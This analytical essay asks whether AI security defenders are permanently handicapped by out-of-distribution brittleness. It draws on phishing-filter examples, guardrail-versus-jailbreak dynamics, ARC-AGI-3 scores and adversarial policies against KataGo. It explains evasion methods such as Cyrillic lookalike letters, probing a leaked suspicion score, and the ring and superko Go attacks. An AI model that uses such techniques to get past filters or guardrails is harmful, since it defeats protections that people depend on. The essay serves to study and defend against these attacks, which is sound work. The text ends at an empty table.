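# Out-of-distribution brittleness of AI in adversarial domains: can AI defenders keep pace with adaptive attackers?

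## The claim, and the terms needed to test it

Out-of-distribution brittleness is the tendency of a machine-learning system to fail on inputs unlike its training data. An image classifier trained on daylight photographs may do badly at night, and a spam filter trained on English emails may let through most spam in Finnish. The unfamiliar inputs in these examples are accidental, but in computer security they are often deliberate. Fraudsters, intruders and malware authors want the defender's system to fail, and they can search for inputs that make it fail. Security teams already use AI to sort email, flag malicious files and monitor networks, so it matters whether this brittleness puts AI defenders at a lasting disadvantage or only a temporary one.

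In spring 2026 Fortuna, a firm that sells security work, argued that the disadvantage is lasting. Its argument has four premises:

1. AI models fail on tasks unlike those in their training.
2. Security is a repeated game in which the opponent chooses the tasks.
3. The opponent can always make new tasks.
4. Attackers need AI only to scale up an idea that a human has already had, while defenders need AI that generalises to ideas it has never met.

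Fortuna concludes that autonomous defence has a structural handicap and that AI defenders need human partners. A firm in that business benefits if people accept this conclusion, which is a reason to check the premises separately but not to think they are false.

Premise 1 is an empirical generalisation about models, and evidence for it goes out of date quickly. Fortuna cites a score of 0.26% for "ChatGPT" on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. DZone's *The Only AI Test That Still Humbles Every Machine* lists that score as GPT-5.4's in March 2026. Premise 2 is close to a definition of security. Premise 3 is needed to justify the word "lasting", because a system's defenders could catch up if attackers ever ran short of new ideas against it.

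Premise 4 contains two claims, and the one about attackers has some support. *Offense at Scale*, by the AI security company Irregular, argues that models can change the economics of an intrusion by speeding up its hardest steps, even if they don't carry out the whole intrusion. But those steps include analysing vulnerabilities and developing exploits (inputs or programs that use a software flaw to do something the software should not allow), which is much more than multiplying a finished human idea. AI attackers may also have to generalise, because a decoy server on the defender's network could be as unfamiliar to them as a new attack is to an AI defender.

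The step to "human partners" also depends on people being able to supply what the model lacks, and to do so in time. Raff, Ashkenazi and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure*, note that an experienced analyst may need hours to weeks to examine a single program in detail. Three of the five authors work at CrowdStrike, which sells defensive software, so they know the workload first-hand but also have a stake in how people see it.

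### Three ways for an input to be unfamiliar

Suppose a company wants to filter out phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or money. Its developers collect a million emails from the past year, label each one as phishing or legitimate, and adjust the filter until its output matches the labels. The emails come from a training distribution, which is the mix of senders, languages, topics and tricks that produced that year's mail, with some kinds common and others rare. An email is out of distribution (OOD) when it is so unlike this mix that the filter's past accuracy is a poor guide to how it will handle that email.

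The boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs is not sharp, and this matters for premise 1. After a failure, one can nearly always find some way in which the input was new. If any novelty makes an input OOD, the premise can never turn out false. It is testable only if someone specifies beforehand what counts as unlike the training data.

Distribution shift is any change between the data a system learned from and the data it meets in use. Much of it is natural, meaning that nobody intends it. A company may open an office in Brazil and start receiving mail in Portuguese, or change its payroll provider and find that the new provider's legitimate messages look like last year's phishing. Raff and colleagues give similar examples from network defence and malware detection: administrators add users and replace machines, and a new version of a compiler (the program that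 turns source code into machine code) can produce a very different file from similar source. They expect every model to face an out-of-distribution environment fairly soon, even if its training labels were perfect. Some of what looks like an attacker's success is therefore the result of natural shift, and researchers have to separate the two before attributing a failure to the attacker.

With a single adversarial input, the mail as a whole has not changed, but one attacker has written a message to get a wrong verdict from the current filter, perhaps by swapping Latin letters for Cyrillic ones that look the same. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) likewise distinguishes AI systems' misbehaviour without any adversary from inputs that attackers construct to get a specific result. Such an input need not look odd to a person, and the employee who opens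 the email with the Cyrillic letters sees an ordinary message.

Adversarial drift is distribution shift that an opponent causes by responding to the defence. When developers train the filter to catch lookalike letters, the attackers notice that their mail no longer arrives and move the dangerous link into a QR code. Once the developers train the filter on QR codes, the attackers start asking people to ring a phone number. Retraining brings the filter back into line with the mail after natural shift, but under adversarial drift it also prompts the attackers' next change. Raff and colleagues point out that retraining a classifier on attacks can also move its decision boundary so that it errs on inputs it used to get right.

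### From an average to a sequence

The usual measure of a filter's quality is an average. Write f for the filter, x for an email and y for its correct label. The loss L(f(x), y) is 1 when the filter gets the email wrong and 0 when it gets it right. For a fixed distribution D the expected loss is

R(f) = the average of L(f(x), y) over emails from D.

Developers estimate this on emails held out of training. If the filter misclassifies 100 of 10,000 such emails, the estimate is 1%. That estimate holds for next month's mail only if that mail also comes from D. After a natural shift, the mail comes from a different distribution, and the loss on it may be higher or lower than 1%.

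Attackers do not draw from D at random. Let A(x) be the set of all versions of a phishing email x that would still fool its reader. An attacker who can find the best version for the purpose will send that one, so the relevant loss is the largest in the set:

R_worst(f) = the average over phishing emails x of the largest L(f(x′), y) for any x′ in A(x).

Worst-case loss can be much larger than average loss. Suppose the filter is tested on 100 phishing emails with 50 versions each, and it misses exactly one version of 60 of the emails and catches everything else. Its average loss is 1.2%, or 60 of 5,000 messages, but its worst-case loss is 60%, because 60 of the 100 emails have a version that gets through. The filter would look excellent in a test on a random sample of versions, because such a test estimates only the average loss.

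The worst case still concerns one filter and one fixed set of options. Premise 2 describes something longer, in which the data of the next round depend on the defence of this one. With fₜ for the filter in round t and Dₜ for the mail it meets,

Dₜ₊₁ = G(fₜ),

where G stands for however attackers respond. The developers gather mail from Dₜ₊₁ and train fₜ₊₁ on it. Once they deploy the new filter, attackers respond to it, and the mail moves on to Dₜ₊₂ = G(fₜ₊₁). The filter always faces a distribution one step later than the one it learned from.

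Such a loop can settle. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (Zhu and Han, 2026) studies it for a guardrail, a filter that blocks harmful requests to a language model, against jailbreaks, prompts written to get past the filter. The paper looks for a fixed point, meaning a defence that is the least burdensome way to keep the failure rate within a set tolerance on the attacks it provokes. Whether repeated retraining reaches that point depends on a number K. If two defences differ by some distance, the best responses to the attacks they provoke differ by at most K times that distance. When K is below 1, each round leaves at most K times the previous gap to the fixed point. With K at 0.5, at most about 3% of the gap is left after five rounds. K grows with the sensitivity of the attacks to the defence, so Zhu and Han can prove convergence only where the defence has a weak effect on what attackers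 do. When K is 1 or more, the theorem doesn't establish whether retraining converges. The paper also reports numerical results in which the guardrail and the hostile prompts settle into a stable equilibrium.

Two of the theorem's assumptions matter for Fortuna's argument. The first is that a given defence always provokes the same distribution of attacks, so attackers may have a large repertoire but do not add to it over time. The second is that at least one defence would meet the failure target by a margin against the attacks provoked by any deployed defence. Someone who holds premise 3, that opponents can always make new tasks, will reject the first assumption and probably the second, and the theorem gives them no reason to change their mind. The theorem does show that a repeated game is not enough to create a lasting handicap. Even when an opponent chooses the tasks in every round, the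 defence can stabilise and keep meeting the target if the supply of attacks is limited in the way the theorem assumes.

### What benchmarks have and security lacks

Much of the published evidence on what AI can do comes from benchmarks, which are sets of tasks that stay the same during testing, with a rule for scoring them. Each task has a known answer, or at least a way to check whether an answer works, and normally nobody profits when the model fails.

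Raff and colleagues show how much difference this makes by comparing coding assistants with static analysis of malware, which means judging whether a program is malicious from its file alone, without running it. A coding assistant has the source code. It can run the program, read the error message and try again, and tests show, at least in part, whether the result does what the user wanted. Nobody wrote the code to deceive the assistant. Programming languages and libraries change slowly, so a method that worked yesterday will work today.

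The malware model has to infer the author's purpose, which may be disguised, from compiled machine code, which is much harder to read than source code. Malware authors pad their files to make them too large to analyse easily, and they exploit places where an operating system departs from its published specification. No test suite can confirm the model's verdict, and experts sometimes disagree about it.

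This is a good reason not to read coding scores as security scores, but it doesn't apply to all of security. Raff and colleagues cite a figure that fewer than 20% of attempted breaches used malware, and some security tasks are much more like coding. Someone who writes an exploit, for example, can find out in seconds whether it works. *The verification asymmetry* (Saghir, 2026) makes this ease of checking the main dividing line for AI in security. It argues that one example is enough to show that a bug exists, whereas nobody can check the claim that all bugs are gone. On this account, attackers often work under conditions close to those of a benchmark. Defenders who look for flaws in their own software do too, so the asymmetry separates finding a flaw from certifying that none remain more clearly than it separates attack from defence.

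Because the tasks are not fixed, even careful evaluators run into trouble. A static test evaluates a defence on a fixed set of attacks or tasks collected beforehand. Raff and colleagues warn that developers can overfit to such a snapshot while attackers go on changing their methods. Splitting the data randomly makes the problem worse, because malicious files from the same period tend to resemble one another, so close relatives of the test files end up in the training set. The usual remedy is to train on files from before some date and test on later ones. This weakens the training, because it holds back the most recent files, which are the most useful for stopping current threats. A split by date also fails to show how attackers would adapt to the new detector, because the later files contain only their responses to the defences of that time.

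A high score against a fixed set of old attacks gives the defender little information, but a low score can show that a defence is inadequate, because a defence that fails against those attacks will also fail against attackers who have kept copies of them. A report that the security writer Schneier recommends in *On AI Security* therefore seems to go too far in claiming that benchmarks do not work for measuring AI capabilities at all, let alone security, which it treats as an emergent property of a whole system.

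### Two hundred tries

The phishing filter stops 99% of attempts. If we assume for now that attempts are independent, the chance that it stops all n of them is 0.99ⁿ, and the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The right-hand column shows the same calculation for a filter that stops 99.9%.

| Attempts | At least one passes a 99% filter | At least one passes a 99.9% filter |
|---|---|---|
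| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 70 | 51% | 7% |
| 200 | 87% | 18% |
| 2,000 | over 99.9% | 86% |

If a defense fails a tenth as often, an attacker needs roughly ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. That helps the defender if each attempt uses up the attacker's resources, but AI is reducing the resources an attempt takes. The page for SANS's *SEC536*, a commercial course on attacking AI systems, quotes Anne Neuberger, who worked on the problem at the US National Security Agency, on attackers who can now "jiggle every doorknob all at once".

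The table treats attempts as independent, which is a simplification. An attacker who sends the identical email 200 times to a filter with fixed rules gets the same verdict every time, so they have in effect tried only once and do worse than the table shows. An adaptive attacker, one who observes or knows the defence and changes the attack to defeat it, does better than the table shows because each attempt can inform the next. Suppose an email has ten features, such as the greeting, the link and the sender's name, and the attacker can write each in two ways. That makes 1,024 combinations. If the filter passes exactly one of them, it stops 99.9% of versions picked at random, and blind search takes about 512 attempts on average. But if the filter also returns a suspicion score that adds up the ten features, the attacker can send one version, then change one feature at a time and note whether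 the score falls. Eleven messages are enough to learn the right setting of all ten. A defender who hides the score and returns only "blocked" removes most of this advantage, so what the attacker could see matters a great deal in any experiment.

The attacker can also reuse any version of a message that gets past the filter, sending it to every employee in the company until a defender notices. Until then, the filter's failure rate on that message is 100%, regardless of its failure rate on last year's mail.

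An attack that does not respond to the defence can give a badly wrong estimate of how robust that defence is. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini, who has broken many published defences, describes one for an image classifier that was right on 92% of ordinary test images. Its designers supplied their own attack, a search that follows the classifier's gradient (the direction in which small changes to the image should increase its error). On the images Carlini tried, accuracy rose to 100% under this attack. Because the attack was helping the classifier instead of testing it, Carlini ran the search in the opposite direction. Adapting the attack in this way takes little ingenuity, but the attacker has to be willing to look at how the defence behaves.

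Attackers benefit from more effort as well as from more information. *Scaling Trends* (2024) studies language models whose sizes span a factor of a thousand and finds that the attack success rate rises smoothly as attackers use more computing power. This rate is the share of attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker reaches a stated goal. Larger size alone did not consistently make models harder to attack. After adversarial training, which trains a system on attacks so that it resists them, larger models often also resisted kinds of attack they had not been trained on. This counts against the strict form of premise 1, which denies such generalisation, but the tests included only new attacks that the experimenters had thought of.

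One theoretical result also favours the attacker. *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (Lechner, Bie and Kamath, 2025) compares two adversaries who tamper with a learner's training data, as an attacker might by planting messages in the mail the filter learns from. An oblivious adversary can alter the distribution the samples come from but cannot pick out individual samples. An adaptive adversary sees the samples and then adds or removes some. Lechner and colleagues construct a class of distributions that is robustly learnable when an oblivious adversary adds samples, but not against an adaptive one, however much data the learner has. They call the problem "somewhat contrived", and it depends on an unbounded range of possible data. According to earlier work they discuss, a learner can close the gap for a wide range of tasks on a finite domain by drawing a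 larger dataset and subsampling it at random. The proof establishes that an adversary who reacts to the samples can prevent robust learning that would succeed against one who does not, but it does not show that this happens to real filters.

All these calculations assume that the attacker's goal is to get past the filter, but the company cares about what happens later, such as someone using a stolen password. Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) describes the probability of a breach as an "OR of ANDs": the attacker needs only one path to succeed, but every step on that path has to work. It argues from this that attackers have a structural advantage, a conclusion like Fortuna's that does not depend on how well models generalise. The model is conceptual, but it shows that a defender can make a breach less likely by making any step on a path harder. If one recipient in ten falls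 for a message that reaches them, a single attempt against the 99% filter yields a password 0.1% of the time, and 200 independent attempts yield at least one with a probability of 18%. If the company also requires a physical security key at login, and the key makes 99% of stolen passwords useless, the probability of getting at least one usable password in 200 attempts drops to 0.2%, even though the filter is no better at recognising unfamiliar emails.

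Raff, Benaroch and Farris make the general case for this way of thinking in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. They argue that the known methods of making a model robust are expensive and reduce its accuracy, and that other design choices may remove the risk without them. If they are right, premises 1 to 3 could all be true of the filter while the company's automated defence as a whole still worked well enough. But attackers also adapt to the later steps, for example by sending a message that persuades an accountant to pay a false invoice, which requires no password.

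## ARC-AGI-3: new tasks without an opponent

Testing the premise that AI models fail on tasks unlike those in their training requires deciding beforehand which tasks count as unlike. ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzles behind Fortuna's figure of 0.26%, comes closer to this than most benchmarks. The ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, released it in March 2026 and describes it in the paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The puzzles are meant to be new to any system that attempts them, but nobody alters them in response to what the system does, which separates the effect of novelty from the effect of an opponent.

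### A game with no instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small computer games. Each shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between moves. The prompt for a language model states that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but does not explain the controls, the rules or what counts as winning. The player has to work these out by acting and watching how the grid changes.

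The designers tried to keep out anything a player could know in advance. The games contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go", and rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. The designers regarded two games as too similar if they found a single program that could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions put together. They also had ten members of the public try each game, and considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them finished every level. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games rests on this check, so it doesn't mean that a typical person solves them all.

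At the start of the public game ka59, the player sees some coloured shapes and does not know which of them it controls. It can try an action, compare the grid before and after, and infer what the action did. After a few trials it needs a theory of the controls, a guess about what ends the level, and a plan for reaching that goal. According to BestHub's *Why GPT‑5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 Score Below 1% on ARC‑AGI‑3*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while treating a click as a way to teleport its character. This theory was wrong, but it was enough to win the first level. The model failed on the second level, which requires matching shapes precisely. A good player has to notice which parts of its theory a level has not tested, and revise them when they turn out to be wrong on the next level.

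The scoring penalises wasted actions. In a 2025 preview, as *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) explains, the organisers ranked entries by levels completed and used the number of actions only to break ties. The two best entries tried as many actions as they could in the hope of hitting on a winning combination. In the released version, if a typical successful person needs h actions for a level and the AI system needs a, the system's score for that level is

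(h / a)²,

up to a ceiling of 115%. A system that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, with level 2 weighing twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. In a five-level game the weights add up to 15, so a system that finishes only the first three levels, at twice the human action count, scores 25% × (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 10%. The score for a game also cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which stops fast play on easy levels from making up for hard ones left unfinished.

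The foundation published 25 of the games as a demonstration. It keeps 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models through their providers' interfaces, and another 55 for its competition. The private games are harder and were designed to share few rules with the public ones. The foundation does not accept scores on the public games as a measure of progress. To show why, it released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves.

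### Six months of scores

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the best model at the March release, with 0.37%. The human baseline was then the second-best of ten players. The April revision of the paper changes this to roughly the median of those who completed a level, and puts Claude Opus 4.6 first with 0.50%. If each game had six levels, a system could get that score by completing the first level of about six games at human pace and nothing in the other 49. Differences between models at this end of the scale therefore carry little information.

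| Date (2026) | Model | Official score |
|---|---|---|
| March, as rescored in April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The June score comes from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), and the Opus 5 score from its *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Astra, an OpenAI model, has two scores because ARC Prize ran it with two harnesses, the software around a model that gives it tools, manages its memory and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness is the same for every provider and lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning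 between requests and condenses long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports compared Astra's 99.9%, from the Provider Adapter, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large rise in under three months.

With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected that AI systems would still need more exploration than people even once they could solve the games, but acknowledges that this no longer holds for the best models.

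The 99.9% score on the semi-private games leaves later models almost no room to improve on that harness. Claude Fable 5.2 is newer than Astra, but PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* compares it with its rivals on a different index. Researchers outside the foundation have been working on harnesses, but *Schema* (September 2026) and *VISTA* (October 2026) both use the 25 public games, so their results cannot extend the series in the table.

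### Recall or reasoning?

In spring, the low scores seemed to support an argument by Chollet and his colleagues in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper. They argue that early language models could only retrieve and blend patterns from their training data. Newer models, which reason in steps before answering, can go further, but only in fields where they have enough knowledge and their developers can check answers exactly, as in programming. Human reasoning, they argue, is not tied to knowledge of a field in this way, so a test that separates reasoning from recall should give people and models a task that neither has seen before. People could do the tasks and the models could not, which suggested that the models' skill at other tasks still depended on training for those particular tasks.

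A low score supports this conclusion only if the test gives the model a fair chance to reason, and OpenAI argued in July that this test did not. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again on each move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

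OpenAI sells the model and the interface with these settings, so it gains from the result, but Chollet accepted much of the point. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes him as ruling out harnesses made for the benchmark and allowing general settings that every customer can use. (The headline's comparison does not work, because OpenAI's 38.3% is for the easier public games and Opus 5's 30.16% is for the semi-private ones.)

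The foundation had its own evidence that clever harnesses do not generalise. It asked researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested them on the rest of the public set. A harness from Duke University took Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87 but left it at 0% on BP35. This shows that the model could read the grid well enough to play, but it is weaker evidence that success on seen games fails to transfer to unseen ones, because the paper does not list TR87 among the researchers' three target games.

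Neither harness settings nor perception explains the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% on the Standard harness. Anyone who took failure on unfamiliar games as evidence that models rely on recall should also take success on them as evidence of reasoning. ARC Prize partly accepts this. It calls Astra's results "meaningful progress towards generalization", but does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence. The recall argument still holds only if the games were no longer unfamiliar by September.

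That could have happened without any leak of the private games. A developer can have a model generate thousands or millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper suggests that something like this happened, deliberately or not, with the two earlier ARC benchmarks, which used static grids. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's own numbering of colours, although the prompt had mentioned neither the benchmark nor the numbering. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) shows how much a model can gain from training on one format. A tiny model, trained from scratch only on ARC data, solved about 76% of the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, but only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2, which has the same grid format but harder rules.

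There is less evidence for ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, and describes results on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules before its first move in a game with common mechanics, but scored lower than Opus 4.8 in one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data from the genre. But the results come from one person's benchmark, cannot show what Anthropic trained on, and concern Opus 5 rather than Astra.

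The first premise therefore depends more on the meaning of "unlike" than Fortuna acknowledges. If the word covers any new game of a known kind, the premise fairly described the best models in March but is false of Astra. If it covers only new kinds of task, the scores don't settle whether the premise is true. Even if training on similar games explains the whole rise in scores, that would be useful to defenders, because it would mean that developers can make an unfamiliar kind of task familiar to a model within about six months. Whether six months is fast enough depends on how often attackers change the kind of attack they use.

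### Memory and price

Astra's results also show how much performance depends on memory. On the Standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5% at low reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. On the Provider Adapter, all six effort settings, including "none", scored between 96.7% and 99.9%. Much of the shortfall on the Standard harness probably came from the model failing to retain what it had already worked out. A company that buys a defensive system gets the harness along with the model, so the higher figure is more relevant to it. But a system that watches a network has to retain what matters for months, while most people can finish these games in minutes.

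The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. The foundation paid its human testers about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses, so Astra cost roughly 27 times as much. On these games, the case for human partners is now their lower price rather than their ability. A company might pay $342 to understand one serious intrusion, but investigating 1,000 alerts a day at that price would cost $342,000 daily.

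### A designer and an opponent

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the foundation's aim as games that are "easy for humans, hard for AI". But the foundation also wanted the games to be solvable, and this shaped almost every part of their design. The first level is easy and introduces the controls. The player can see which level it has reached, so it knows when a plan has worked. It has unlimited time to think, and restarting a level uses one action, according to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026). ARC Prize cautions that the games have deterministic, closed-ended rules and do not represent the complexity of the real world.

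An intruder gives a defender none of this help. The intrusion continues while the defender thinks, and a wrong guess may shut down a server that customers need. What the defender has learned can also go out of date. In ka59, a player who has learned what a click does can rely on it in later levels, but an intruder who finds one route blocked will look for another.

The foundation also discarded or reworked games that too few people could solve, whereas an attacker keeps only the attempts that the defence cannot handle. Astra's 99.9% is therefore an average rather than a worst-case score, and an opponent is not limited to a fixed set of 55 games.

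The foundation's experience suggests that making new tasks can take a lot of work. It tested 414 candidate games on 486 people, and its designers often found it harder to come up with ideas than to write working code. This is weak evidence against the premise that an opponent can always make new tasks, because an attack only has to work, while the foundation's games had to be fair, solvable and unlike all the others. The lookalike letters that got a phishing email past a filter in the earlier example would not have passed the foundation's test of novelty.

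For similar reasons, Fortuna could not infer much about security from the low spring scores. The games are designed to exclude prior knowledge, which security work relies on heavily. A new attack usually uses a known file format and protocol, and often a known trick, so a model that could not play the game ka59 might still recognise the attack.

The games may resemble an attacker's work more than a defender's, because an intruder exploring an unfamiliar network also sees what each action changes and knows when an attempt has worked. If Astra's skill at exploring carries over to security, attackers could use it too.

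## Superhuman Go programs that lose to weaker opponents

Go programs overtook the best humans about a decade ago, but in experiments from 2022 to 2024, researchers repeatedly beat the strongest public program with opponents that play Go badly. These results suggest that great skill in ordinary play does not protect a system from hostile opponents. Unlike ARC-AGI-3, which gives a model unfamiliar games and no opponent, Go keeps the same rules, and the difficulty comes from the other player.

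### How KataGo chooses a move

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo is an open-source Go program that David Wu published in 2019. For any position, its neural network's two main outputs are a policy, which gives each possible next move a probability, and a value, which estimates the chance of winning. The network learns through self-play, in which a system trains by playing copies of itself or opponents that learn at the same time.

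KataGo can play straight from the policy, but it normally searches first. It follows a line of plausible moves from the current position until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program uses the result to update its estimate of every move on the line. Each such walk is a visit, so the number of visits per move measures the amount of search. In simplified form, each step of the walk takes the move with the highest

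Q + P × √N / (1 + n),

where Q is the average value found so far for that move, P is the policy's probability for it, N is the number of visits to the position and n is the number of visits to the move. The second term directs some visits to moves that the program has rarely tried, but it favours those that the policy rates highly.

The search can therefore inherit the network's mistakes. In an invented example, the network wrongly gives one move a 90% chance of winning. The correct move has a policy probability of only 0.1%, and its single visit so far returned a value of 50%. Under the formula, the correct move gets its second visit only after about 640,000 visits to the position, so a program can look at a huge number of positions and still miss a simple reply.

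### An opponent trained on a frozen copy

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for an opponent that would beat KataGo without being good at Go. They froze the strongest KataGo network of the time, from June 2022, so that it could not learn, and had a new network, the adversary, play against it repeatedly. The adversary learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

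A network that starts from random weights loses almost every game to a strong program, so it has little to learn from. The researchers therefore first trained the adversary against an early, weak version of KataGo and switched to a stronger one whenever the adversary's win rate passed a threshold. After reaching the latest version, they gradually increased the amount of search KataGo used.

Wang and colleagues also changed how the adversary searched. In self-play, a program uses its own network to predict its opponent's replies. The adversary instead used the frozen KataGo network to predict KataGo's replies, so it could find moves that were good against KataGo even if they would be poor against a competent player. This requires what they call grey-box access, meaning the attacker can run KataGo's network on any position but cannot read its weights.

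The first adversary exploited the way Go games end. A game ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules that KataGo was trained and configured to use, an area doesn't count as territory if it contains enemy stones, even doomed ones. The adversary left such stones in KataGo's areas, waited for KataGo to pass too early, and then passed too. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. Training the adversary took 20.4 GPU-days (days of computation on one Nvidia V100 chip), or 0.13% of the researchers' estimate for training KataGo.

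The first adversary's wins arguably depended on a technicality of scoring. The researchers added a fixed rule that stops KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. They trained a second adversary against the patched program, and it found a different weakness. None of its wins used the passing trick, so the rule held even against an attacker trained to beat it.

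### A ring of stones

The second adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group around a small group of the adversary's stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring and fills its liberties. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, which has few liberties and cannot defend itself, but it plays elsewhere until the ring has one liberty left. The adversary then fills that liberty and captures the ring, which usually decides the game.

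For most of such a game, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99%, and it often collapses only one move before the capture. The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but loses to human amateurs. Wang and colleagues stress these results because they show that the adversary has found a weakness in KataGo and is not simply a stronger player.

The attack still worked when KataGo used large amounts of search. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but it lost 97% of games to the adversary, which used only 600 visits. KataGo lost 82% of 50 games with a million visits and 72% of 50 with ten million, which take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists positions in which KataGo failed to find the right move even after a billion visits.

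One of the researchers, the Go expert Kellin Pelrine, studied the adversary's games and learned to play the attack without a computer's help. The project's collection *Human games* reports that he used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server in 14 of 15 games. He also won a game after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, enough for a professional to beat practically anyone. Other people have since used ring attacks against several other leading programs.

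In Fortuna's fourth premise, attackers use AI to scale up an idea that a human has already had. Here, an AI system found the idea and a human carried it out. The premise fits this case better on what each side has to know. The adversary could beat KataGo while playing poorly against everyone else, but KataGo has to cope with every opponent that someone might train.

An amateur can defend against the ring attack almost every time, which also gives some support to Fortuna's conclusion that AI defenders need human partners. But someone has to know when to call the amateur, and calling whenever KataGo's estimate became uncertain would often have left only one move to go. An observer who distrusted the estimate and watched the board for rings would have done better, but only after someone had discovered that rings were the problem.

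### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's public training run added adversarial training in December 2022, starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions with the ring attack under way. That share grew to a few tenths of a percent as players reported other kinds of ring. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games, even with KataGo limited to 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then retrained the adversary against the new network, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, again with a ring.

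In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the first attack, attacked KataGo networks that had trained on ring positions for a year or more. They also tested two defences of their own.

One new adversary won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, using another form of ring. A second adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits with an attack that uses no ring. In this "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then needs to take one back. Go's superko rule, which forbids a move that repeats an earlier board position, blocks the recapture, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network even receives a marker for moves that the rule forbids.

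Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. Tseng and colleagues then trained another ring adversary, which beat KataGo's May 2024 network in 75% of games at 4,096 visits.

For their own first defence, they deliberately repeated the cycle for nine rounds. In each round, they trained a KataGo network against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved network. The network played the adversary in 18% of its training games and itself in the rest. With enough search, it learned to beat each adversary it had trained against in more than 95% of games, and it kept its resistance to the earlier ones. But the adversary from the ninth round still won 59% of games against the final network at 4,096 visits.

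That last adversary had trained against the defence in every round, so the researchers also trained one that had not. They started from an early version of the first adversary that had not yet learned to use rings, and trained it only against the final network. It still found a ring attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits.

Their other defence was to use a transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. A convolutional network combines information from neighbouring points on the board. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large groups. A transformer can relate distant points directly, so Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch to play Go. They estimate that it reached top human level at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. A retrained ring adversary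 still beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

The figures below come from Tseng and colleagues. The last column gives the adversary's total training compute as a share of the target's. This total includes the compute used to train any earlier adversary from which the current one was developed.

| Target | Adversary | Target's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
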